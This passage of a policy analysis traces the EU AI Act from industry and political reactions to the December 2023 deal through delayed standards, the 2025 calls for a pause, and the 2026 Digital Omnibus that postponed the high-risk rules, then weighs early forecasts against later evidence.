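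The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, supported the rules on very large models because it expected its members to build on those models and wanted legal certainty when they did. It also welcomed model contract clauses that small companies could use in negotiations with large ones. It thought the threshold of 10^25 operations probably covered only three companies, all American, while an expert quoted in European AI Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal* counted only one model, GPT-4. On either count, no European developer yet faced the stricter duties, which weakens CCIA Europe's warning that the Act might chase away European champions. But the alliance overstated its case in suggesting that the criteria excluded small companies. They still had to meet the basic duties if they developed foundation models, and a successful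 European developer could cross the threshold later.

The alliance's president, Oliver Grün, also warned about the large number of new EU laws. He said the Act might hinder innovation after all unless practical rules for applying these laws came soon. The European Tech Alliance was more positive, and praised the negotiators for regulating high-risk uses while avoiding "overly burdensome rules".

DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, had asked in November for a quick agreement, although it disliked the two tiers. Its members, several million companies from kiosk owners to multinationals, mostly use AI rather than develop it. DIHK argued that such companies were already adopting AI and needed legal certainty to plan. It wanted binding transparency duties for foundation models and did not think the G7's voluntary code of conduct, agreed that October, should replace them. It said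 small companies in particular had to be able to rely on what their suppliers told them. But DIHK also asked the negotiators not to leave important questions to later legislation, which was hard to combine with a quick deal.

Supporters and critics both appealed to legal certainty. BusinessEurope found too many open questions in the deal when measured against a finished law, while the German AI Association compared it with the prospect of no law before the elections. Companies learned from the deal that rules were coming and roughly whom they would affect. This was useful to a company deciding whether to enter a high-risk market, but much less useful to an engineer who had to build a compliant product.

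### Breton, Macron and Vestager

Breton answered the familiar objections on the night of the deal, before most of the associations had commented. He called the Act a "launchpad" for European start-ups and researchers, and said it would give them legal certainty. He claimed that companies "backed by non-EU countries" had tried to discourage the EU by calling regulation too complicated, too slow and hostile to innovation. That claim did not address the objections of France Digitale or the small German companies in Bitkom. He also said negotiators had "carefully calibrated" the approach to large models during the trilogue, to avoid an excessive burden. He meant to reassure companies, but his remark supports the view that negotiators settled important parts of the scheme at the very end.

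On 11 December, President Emmanuel Macron told an audience in Toulouse that the Act was "not a good idea", according to Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* (2023). He warned that Europe might regulate "things that we no longer produce or invent", and said the EU would have to re-examine the rules if it lost leaders or pioneers because of them. He said France was close behind Britain, which would have no such rules on foundation models, and that both were far behind the US and China.

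Macron had a different concern about timing, which was that Europe would regulate before its competitors did and before it had an industry of its own. Kramer Levin's *France's take on artificial intelligence and on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that, at the VivaTech trade show earlier in the year, he had described the worst case as a Europe that invested much less than the US and China, failed to create champions and yet started with regulation.

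Macron's comparison with Britain is weaker than it looks, because the rules would also bind British developers who sold in the EU. In Toulouse he cited Mistral as an example of French genius, according to Računalniške novice's *Emmanuel Macron warns that the new act on artificial intelligence may hinder* (2023). The prospect of the Act had not deterred two American venture capital firms, Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed, which had just led Mistral's €385 million funding round. A single round is thin evidence, though, and the investors may have expected lighter treatment for open-source models. Računalniške novice also reported early talks between France, Germany and Italy about amending or blocking the law, though its unnamed sources expected the text to pass.

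Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, replied in a Financial Times interview that PYMNTS dates to 29 December. Slashdot's *EU Competition Chief Defends AI Act After Macron's Attack* quotes her as saying that the Act would "not harm innovation and research, but actually enhance it". She conceded part of Macron's case, saying that European companies had less access to venture capital than their American rivals and that regulation alone would not solve that. ANSA (2024) reports that she thought clear rules would create confidence in the market, but that Europe also needed investment and people willing to use the technology. She added that developers of foundation models would know precisely what regulators would look for, although the negotiators had not yet published a text that set this out.

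## From the final vote to the postponement of 2026

Germany and France dropped their opposition to the December 2023 deal within two months. When the German government decided at the end of January 2024 to accept the text, Bitkom (2024) welcomed the end of the uncertainty. Its president, Ralf Wintergerst, said that approval could improve the "urgently needed" legal certainty for companies, but that much would depend on how authorities interpreted the rules. The member states' representatives endorsed the text on 2 February, and Parliament adopted it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46.

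Two other critics were less conciliatory. CCIA Europe called the text vague. France Digitale called the March vote bittersweet, but it also published a guide to help start-ups comply. From then on, the argument over timing was mostly about whether companies could be ready by the law's deadlines.

### Late standards and late authorities

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The negotiators had not tied these dates to the technical standards that companies would need.

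The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for those standards in May 2023, seven months before the deal, and wanted them by April 2025, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. That would have left companies 16 months to apply them. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management systems, came out in October 2026, when the others were still unfinished.

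A company can comply without a harmonised standard, but it can't be sure a regulator will accept its reading of the requirements. Providers of biometric systems had a bigger problem, because without standards or common specifications all of them would have needed a notified body. National authorities approve those bodies, and governments were late in setting up the authorities too.

In Germany, for example, the Bundestag was only due to pass the law naming the national authorities on 11 June 2026, although the Act's rules on these authorities had applied since August 2025. Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) welcomed the choice of the Federal Network Agency as the central authority, but warned that the 16 federal states might still interpret the Act in 16 different ways.

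In the recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union gave both delays as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. It also acknowledged that the delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

### The letters of summer 2025

The campaign for a pause began with the rules on foundation models, which were due to apply from 2 August 2025. Storyboard18 reported that in June 2025 CCIA Europe asked EU leaders to halt important parts of the Act because guidance for the developers of these models was still missing.

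On 30 June, Sifted published a letter from almost 30 founders, investors and other industry figures in *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish healthcare company Kry, had started drafting it a few days earlier, after Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a freeze. The signatories included Anton Osika of the coding company Lovable and Steffen Tjerrild of the AI video company Synthesia. They called the existing plan a "rushed ticking time bomb" and asked for a pause to produce a workable plan.

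Alexandru Voica, Synthesia's head of corporate affairs, worried more specifically that without a harmonised baseline, each member state would interpret and enforce the rules differently. This is a decent reason to delay the high-risk rules, which are mostly a matter for national authorities, but a poor reason to delay the rules on foundation models, which only the Commission supervises.

Larger companies followed on 3 July with an open letter called "Stop the Clock", published by the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst. They asked the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" before important duties took effect, covering both the high-risk rules and the duties on foundation models, which were only a month away. They wanted to give companies time to prepare and the EU time to simplify the rules further. Simplification would go well beyond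 waiting for standards, because the EU could rewrite duties that nobody had yet tried to meet.

Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that nearly 50 chief executives backed the letter. The initiative's own list has 58 names, including the heads of Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML, Mercedes-Benz, TotalEnergies and Mistral. None of the four associations that had criticised the December 2023 deal is on the list, but the European AI Forum and the German AI Association are. Both had welcomed the deal, expecting legal certainty from it. A year and a half later, companies had the law but neither the standards nor the code of practice for foundation models, so the two associations had some reason to change their minds.

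The Commission refused the next day. At the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), spokesperson Thomas Regnier said there would be no pause and no grace period, because Parliament and the Council had written the deadlines into law and the Commission had to enforce them. A journalist pointed out that the standards were not expected until the following summer, although the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had just said they would be ready in a month. Regnier answered that they "will be ready when they will be ready". Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) noted that several EU governments had also been pressing for a pause. The Commission could not move the dates alone, but it could propose a law to do so, and Regnier mentioned that a simplification package was coming later in the year.

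A second reply came on 9 July from 43 organisations and nine academics and other experts, in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). They opposed any delay and wanted the Commission to focus on enforcing the Act. They found it especially regrettable that companies were citing late standards, because they held industry mainly responsible for the lateness.

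The letter's signatories gave no evidence that companies had deliberately slowed the standards work, although a company that benefits from a delay has little reason to hurry. CEN and CENELEC had also received their first request before the law had a final text. Start-ups with nobody on a standards committee had not caused the problem. Industry had not caused the delay in setting up national authorities either, since that was the governments' job.

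The Commission kept to its position into the autumn. On 22 September, Commission official Yvo Volman told members of Parliament that an "overall moratorium" was not being considered, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). Two months later, the Commission proposed a partial moratorium.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed on 19 November 2025, would have started applying the high-risk rules some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. Companies would not have known the date in advance. France Digitale opposed the mechanism for that reason in March 2026 and asked for fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The negotiators chose those dates when they reached a deal on 7 May.

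Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council of the EU adopted it on 29 June. (Marcelin says both institutions adopted it on 29 May, which is too early.) The presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 8 July, and it came into force on 27 July, three days after publication, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Companies therefore learned for certain less than two weeks before the August 2026 deadline that it no longer applied to high-risk systems.

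| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on foundation models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
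| Ban on "nudification" systems | None | 2 December 2026 |

In December 2023, DigitalEurope and Allied for Startups objected that the rules on foundation models had been added to the Act late. Those rules took effect on time, but the EU postponed the high-risk rules, which were much older.

The law also changes some duties, and the largest change for industry concerns machinery. One example is a factory robot with AI that stops its arm when a worker comes too close. Under the original Act, its manufacturer would have had to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements as well as the EU's machinery regulation. Now only the machinery regulation applies directly to most aspects of the robot. But the Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation by August 2028. These must give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's, so the manufacturer will still have to manage the risks of its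 AI and document how the system works.

Small and medium-sized companies may now use a simplified quality management system, which the original Act allowed only for the very smallest. The quality management system was the largest item in the estimate behind DigitalEurope's €300,000 figure. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. Software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient doesn't perform a safety function, though it can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people.

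The new ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended for this purpose. Selling a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images also breaks it, unless the provider has taken reasonable measures to prevent them. Pisonero Hernández links the ban to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

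The Commission's proposal did not include the ban, and lawmakers added it within months. This is evidence against Bitkom's fear in 2023 that the Act would be hard to amend. But the approaching August deadline put unusual pressure on everyone to agree, so the next amendment may take longer.

### Reactions to the postponement

DigitalEurope's *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), published in February, asked lawmakers to pass the postponement quickly but take more time over the rest of the law. Bonefeld-Dahl warned that rushing the reform would "freeze unresolved problems for years". The industry had earlier complained of haste over the AI Act itself, which the new law was meant to repair.

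After the May deal she declared "Draghi 1, Red Tape 0", a reference to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. In *AI omnibus* (2026), DigitalEurope celebrated the change for machinery and regretted that medical devices had not received the same treatment. The negotiators had thus achieved one of the structural reforms that she had thought could not be made quickly.

DigitalEurope said the machinery change would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. The figure comes from a study published by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. Robert Kilian, the study's first-named author, had signed the "Stop the Clock" letter for the association. The claimed saving is almost twice DigitalEurope's own upper limit of €319,000 for a small company's costs, and a manufacturer can hardly save more than the rules would have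 cost it. It will also still have to meet the AI requirements that the Commission adds to the machinery regulation.

The same press release repeats a forecast that the AI Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The forecast comes from the 2021 Center for Data Innovation report whose figures CEPS had called grossly exaggerated.

CCIA Europe's *AI Omnibus* (2026) called the postponement the "bare minimum" while standards were missing. It specifically objected that generative AI companies would have almost no time to prepare for the labelling rules due on 2 August, because the code of practice and guidelines would be ready only at about the same time. This criticism was fair for new systems, but providers with systems already on the market got four more months for machine-readable marking.

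CCIA Europe also objected that companies must still register a system in the EU database if they decide it is exempt from the high-risk rules. France Digitale had wanted this duty removed too. Lawmakers shortened the form but kept the duty, with good reason, since outsiders would otherwise have trouble finding out who had used the exemption.

Bitkom moved from disappointment to qualified approval. In November, it dismissed many of the corrections in the wider digital package as cosmetic (Bitkom, 2025). In May, it called the deal a good signal for industrial AI and the delay "urgently needed", but wanted the machinery solution extended to medical devices and radio equipment (Bitkom, 2026). The German AI Association had welcomed the proposal from the start as a first ray of hope for AI companies (KI Bundesverband, 2025). France Digitale also considered it generally beneficial to start-ups and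 supported the "nudification" ban.

Opponents thought the EU should not have reopened the Act. The digital-rights group EDRi complained in *AI Omnibus deal* that lawmakers were weakening safeguards before some of the most important had started to apply. *EU*, a joint appeal by Amnesty International, EDRi and other groups, added that the deal would encourage more lobbying. That risk is real, because companies that expect another postponement have less reason to prepare. But the opponents' alternative was to enforce the high-risk rules in August 2026 without most of the standards and, in some countries, without a working authority. A job applicant in one of those countries would have gained new protections but might have found no authority to enforce them.

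In Parliament, the Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", while the conservative ECR group abstained because it thought the law simplified too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) also found the changes "more cosmetic than real". She considers the high-risk rules excessive, and postponing them does not reduce what they require.

### The forecasts of 2023

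Mistral is the obvious test of the June 2023 letter's forecast that companies and capital would leave Europe. It raised €385 million in December 2023, about €600 million in June 2024 and €1.7 billion in September 2025, when it was valued at €11.7 billion. ASML provided €1.3 billion of the last round. The heads of both companies had signed the "Stop the Clock" letter in July 2025. ASML invested even though the Commission had refused their request and the duties on foundation models had begun to apply.

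Mistral's fundraising counts against a general flight of capital. So does Black Forest Labs, another signatory in 2025, which began developing image models in Germany in 2024, the year Parliament passed the Act. But neither example shows that the Act was harmless. Mistral might have raised more without it, and one company's success doesn't show whether other founders gave up or started in California.

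Europe receives less than 10% of global AI investment, according to DigitalEurope, but it was already far behind in 2023, so the low share is not evidence that the Act drove money away. Even a falling share could have other causes, such as American companies' enormous spending on data centres. The forecast about talent is also hard to test by counting departures, because higher pay and better access to computing power attract engineers to the United States whatever the EU does. In 2025, the start-ups and investors were still saying that companies might leave, as the executives had in 2023.

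Thirteen independent experts drew up the code of practice for developers of foundation models, with contributions from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and the Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025, according to King & Spalding (2025). Developers then had about three weeks before their duties began, so the complaint about late guidance was justified.

Even so, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed the code that summer, Mistral within weeks of asking for a two-year pause. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The companies that signed evidently considered the code workable, though most of them can afford large legal departments. Signing also gave them less legal protection than harmonised standards would, because only those standards create a presumption that a developer complies. As Marcelin notes, the Commission had not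 even requested any for foundation models by October 2026.

The AI Office has had little time to check whether signatories are complying. The Commission could fine developers of foundation models only from 2 August 2026, a year after their duties took effect, and had to rely on cooperation until then. The Omnibus extends the office's supervision to more products built on a company's own models and to AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Lawmakers also told the Commission to give the office enough money and permanent staff. After four months of full powers, it is too early to judge how strictly or quickly the office will enforce the rules.

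The gap in regulation between Europe and the United States has narrowed for the largest developers. Since January 2026, California has required them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York will introduce similar duties in January 2027, as The Paypers describes in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These state laws cover only developers of the most advanced models, so the gap could still widen for companies such as recruitment software vendors when the EU's high-risk rules apply.

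Until then, nobody can test the forecasts about those rules. No company has yet had to put a CE marking on a high-risk system under the Act, so France Digitale's view that the process would be slow and costly remains a prediction, and the €300,000 figure is still an estimate. Some companies have already spent money preparing for August 2026, but part of that expense comes from the missing standards and would not arise if the standards were ready. Nobody knows yet whether the rules will help people whom an AI system has wrongly rejected for a job or a loan.

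The evidence will also arrive slowly after December 2027. A provider that has lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major improvements.
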